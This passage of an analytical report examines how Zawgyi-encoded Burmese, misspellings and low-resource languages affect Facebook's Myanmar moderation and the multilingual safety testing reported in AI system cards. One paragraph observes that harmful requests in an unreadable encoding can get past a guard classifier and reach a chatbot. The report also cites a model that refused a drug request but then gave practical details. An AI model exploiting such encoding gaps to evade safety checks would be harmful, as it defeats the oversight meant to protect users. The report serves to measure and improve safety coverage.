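Short messages are hard to classify because they contain few pairs. If each pair in a Zawgyi message lowers the score by 0.5, twenty pairs give a score of −10 and a 99.995% probability of Zawgyi, but three pairs give only −1.5 and 82%. Some short strings cannot be classified at all. For instance, the last syllable of the example, မာ, has the same two code points in both encodings.

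Google does not need to convert a query when conversion would change nothing. Carr and colleagues found this was true of most of the uncertain queries. For the remaining 3%, Google could search for both the original and the converted text.

Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* describes a detector of the same kind, built with Google's open-source library. Facebook trained it on public Facebook posts because they are shorter and less formal than web pages and contain more slang, abbreviations and typos, but it acknowledged that accuracy was lower on comments and messages, which are often very short. Some people also wrote the same post in both encodings, so a single label would be wrong for half of it.

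Beyond detection, Facebook had to deal with Burmese text from status updates, user names, comments, video subtitles and private messages, and no single program handled all of them. A developer that adds input repair to a chatbot may face a similar problem, because a converter that covers only typed messages would leave text from uploaded files and search results unrepaired.

### The effect on moderation

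According to Facebook, the many ways of writing the same word in Zawgyi made it hard to train classifiers to detect posts that broke its rules. The same insult could reach a classifier as two unrelated sequences of code points. Facebook therefore converted all content to Unicode before classification, an early example of input repair in a large product.

Su reported that users flagged few posts in Burmese, and attributed this to font problems, weaknesses in the reporting tools and unfamiliarity with Facebook's rules. Someone with a Zawgyi phone could not properly read Help Center instructions written in Unicode. The same incompatibility could therefore weaken automatic detection and also reduce the user reports that might have made up for it.

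Facebook's best-known figure is the share of content removed for hate speech in Myanmar that the company found before any user reported it. This share rose from 13% in the last quarter of 2017 to 52% in the second quarter of 2018. Su credited investments in both technology and people, so the increase does not show how much difference conversion made. Facebook had more than 60 Burmese-language reviewers by June 2018 and planned to have at least 100 by the end of the year.

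The order of events also makes the new converter an unlikely cause of that rise. Facebook says it worked to keep Zawgyi from confusing the classifiers after it removed Zawgyi as an option for new users, a step Su announced only in August 2018. An older converter based on handwritten rules may have contributed earlier. The 52% is also a share of removed posts, not of all hate speech, so it would rise if users reported fewer posts, even if the classifiers had not improved.

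Neither of Facebook's two accounts compares how many hateful posts one classifier missed when run on the same posts in both encodings, which would have measured the effect directly. The accounts show that the encoding problem was serious enough for Facebook to rebuild part of its moderation system, but not how many harmful posts stayed online because of it.

This evidence also applies indirectly to chatbots, because Facebook's classifiers labeled posts, while a chatbot has to understand a request and decide whether to help. A classifier that cannot read Zawgyi misses the hate speech, but a chatbot that cannot read it is also unable to give useful help. The comparison is closer for a guard classifier, because harmful requests in Zawgyi will get past a guard that cannot read them and reach a chatbot that can.

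A language model could learn to read Zawgyi from web text, but cleaning pipelines such as the one Kudugunta and colleagues used convert it to Unicode. The training data then contains fewer examples of an encoding that some users may still type in.

### Moderation in Myanmar today

Between August 2025 and July 2026, Human Rights Myanmar collected 232 public Facebook posts that it judged serious enough for international human rights law to permit or require restrictions (*A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar*, 2026). More than half targeted the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The researchers watched each post for a month, reported those that were still online, and appealed whenever Facebook rejected a report.

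| Stage | Posts removed | Posts still online |
|---|---|---|
| One month without intervention | 132 | 100 |
| After reports | 3 | 97 |
| After appeals | 13 | 84 |

Facebook shows the same notice no matter why a post disappeared, so users may have deleted some of the 132 posts themselves. The sample also does not represent all hate speech in Myanmar. The researchers found posts through keyword searches, Facebook's recommendations and referrals from other groups, and they left out the most dangerous ones, which they reported immediately.

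The analysis does not consider encoding, so its results cannot show whether encoding still plays a part. Other explanations have more support. Most report rejections came exactly 96 or 120 hours after submission, and most appeal rejections came after exactly 156 hours. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that Facebook may have closed some cases automatically at a deadline without assessing them, although batch processing could produce the same pattern. If cases did expire this way, a classifier's ability to read the text had no effect on the outcome of those cases.

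Facebook had also changed its policy, announcing in January 2025 that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and the most severe violations. Its worldwide removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. Facebook does not publish these figures by country, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fall was larger in Myanmar.

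Human Rights Myanmar could check whether encoding had an effect by running its saved posts through an encoding detector and comparing how many Zawgyi and Unicode posts disappeared. The sample might be too small. If 23 of the 232 posts were in Zawgyi, a difference of up to about 20 percentage points could be due to chance. The keyword searches could also have missed Zawgyi posts if Facebook's search did not match words across the two encodings. The 2017 and 2018 figures are too old to show how much Burmese text is still in Zawgyi.

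### Languages in developers' safety tests

AI developers usually publish a system card, a document that describes safety tests and their results, with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports tests with harmful requests in 16 policy areas. The requests were in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, none of which is a low-resource language.

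Anthropic reports combined results for the seven languages. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer gives the model), 94.67% of responses were harmless. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, where a system prompt includes safety instructions, 99.53% were. These tests left out the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, such as real-time monitoring.

The combined figures limit how high the harmful response rate can be in any one language. If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts and all the harmful responses were in one of them, that language's rate would be 37% without a system prompt but only 3.3% on claude.ai. The claude.ai result is therefore fairly strong evidence of safety on single requests in all seven languages. There could still be a large gap between languages in the result without a system prompt, and that result matters to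 companies that build their own products on the model and write their own instructions.

Anthropic probably has enough data to report the languages separately. The 94.67% figure has a margin of error of 0.73 points. If this is a 95% margin and the responses were independent, the test included roughly 3,600 responses, or about 520 per language. That would be enough to estimate a harmful response rate near 5% to within about two points. The unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview did compare languages.

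Most of the variation that Anthropic discusses is due to topic. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored almost two points below Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. The model often refused the explicit request but then gave practical details meant to reduce harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 likewise attributes a slightly lower score mainly to requests about drugs.

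A response counted as "harmless" if it did not facilitate the requested harm, so even an irrelevant response would qualify. Fable 5.1 refused no benign requests on the same topics and in the same languages without a system prompt, and 0.34% on claude.ai, so over-refusal does not explain the high scores. The model is also unlikely to have misunderstood requests in these languages, given how much text they have online.

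The other safety tests are less multilingual. In the child safety tests, 99.90% of responses to single harmful requests were harmless without a system prompt, but the model behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer conversations. Anthropic states that the single-request results cover all the tested languages but doesn't say which languages the conversations were in. This omission matters because Marx and Dunaiski found far more harmful answers in conversations than in single requests.

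Anthropic also runs an automated audit in which one model probes another in about 4,100 simulated sessions, looking for misuse and other bad behavior. It lists language as one of the audit's blind spots because most sessions are in English, so the scores underweight problems that are more likely to occur in other languages. The card's table of contents lists no test of misspelled, romanized or corrupted text.

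Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 with its own system card, so the Fable 5.1 results describe the previous version.

Some multilingual tests in safety documents measure general knowledge rather than safety. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that classifies content according to a written policy, on a general knowledge exam that professional translators had put into 14 languages. It performed as well as the ordinary gpt-oss models. But a model could do well on this exam in Swahili and still miss a threat written in Swahili slang, and OpenAI notes that the exam does not directly assess how well gpt-oss-safeguard classifies content.

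Tests built from real messages come closer to covering misspellings and mixed languages. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests drawn partly from actual use. These requests may include typos, romanized text and code-switching, but an overall improvement does not show whether the model improved on any of them. OpenAI could find out by labeling the existing requests by language, script and type of corruption, then comparing the models' results on each group.

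### Incident reports and usage data

Incident reports could show that failures happen outside tests. One example would be a documented case of a chatbot giving dangerous instructions in Hausa, with the original messages included. Showing that the language caused the failure would also require a comparison with the same request in clean English.

A lack of reported failures is weaker evidence that a system is safe in a given language. Before a failure becomes public, someone has to send a harmful request in that language, the model has to answer it, and someone has to recognize the answer as harmful, report it and make the report public. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 harmful requests in a language in a year and answers 10% of them harmfully. If people or monitoring systems notice 5% of the 100 harmful answers, and one in ten of those becomes public, the expected number of published incidents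 is 0.5. Even with this high rate of harmful answers, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no published incidents that year.

People who successfully misuse a chatbot have no reason to report it. Misuse is also likely to be hardest to detect in the languages where the model is weakest, because fewer reviewers can read them and the monitoring tools are less accurate. In Myanmar, for example, Facebook received few reports of harmful posts in Burmese during a period when, by its own admission, it was too slow to prevent hate on its platform.

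A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Usage data would show how often people send each kind of text. Google's 2017 count of Burmese queries is a useful model because it measured which encodings people used and included a category for uncertain cases. A chatbot developer could publish similar counts for romanized Hindi, code-switching and mojibake without releasing any messages. Evaluators could use the counts to weight separate test results when combining them into an overall harmful response rate, but the counts would not show whether the model handles any of these kinds of text safely.
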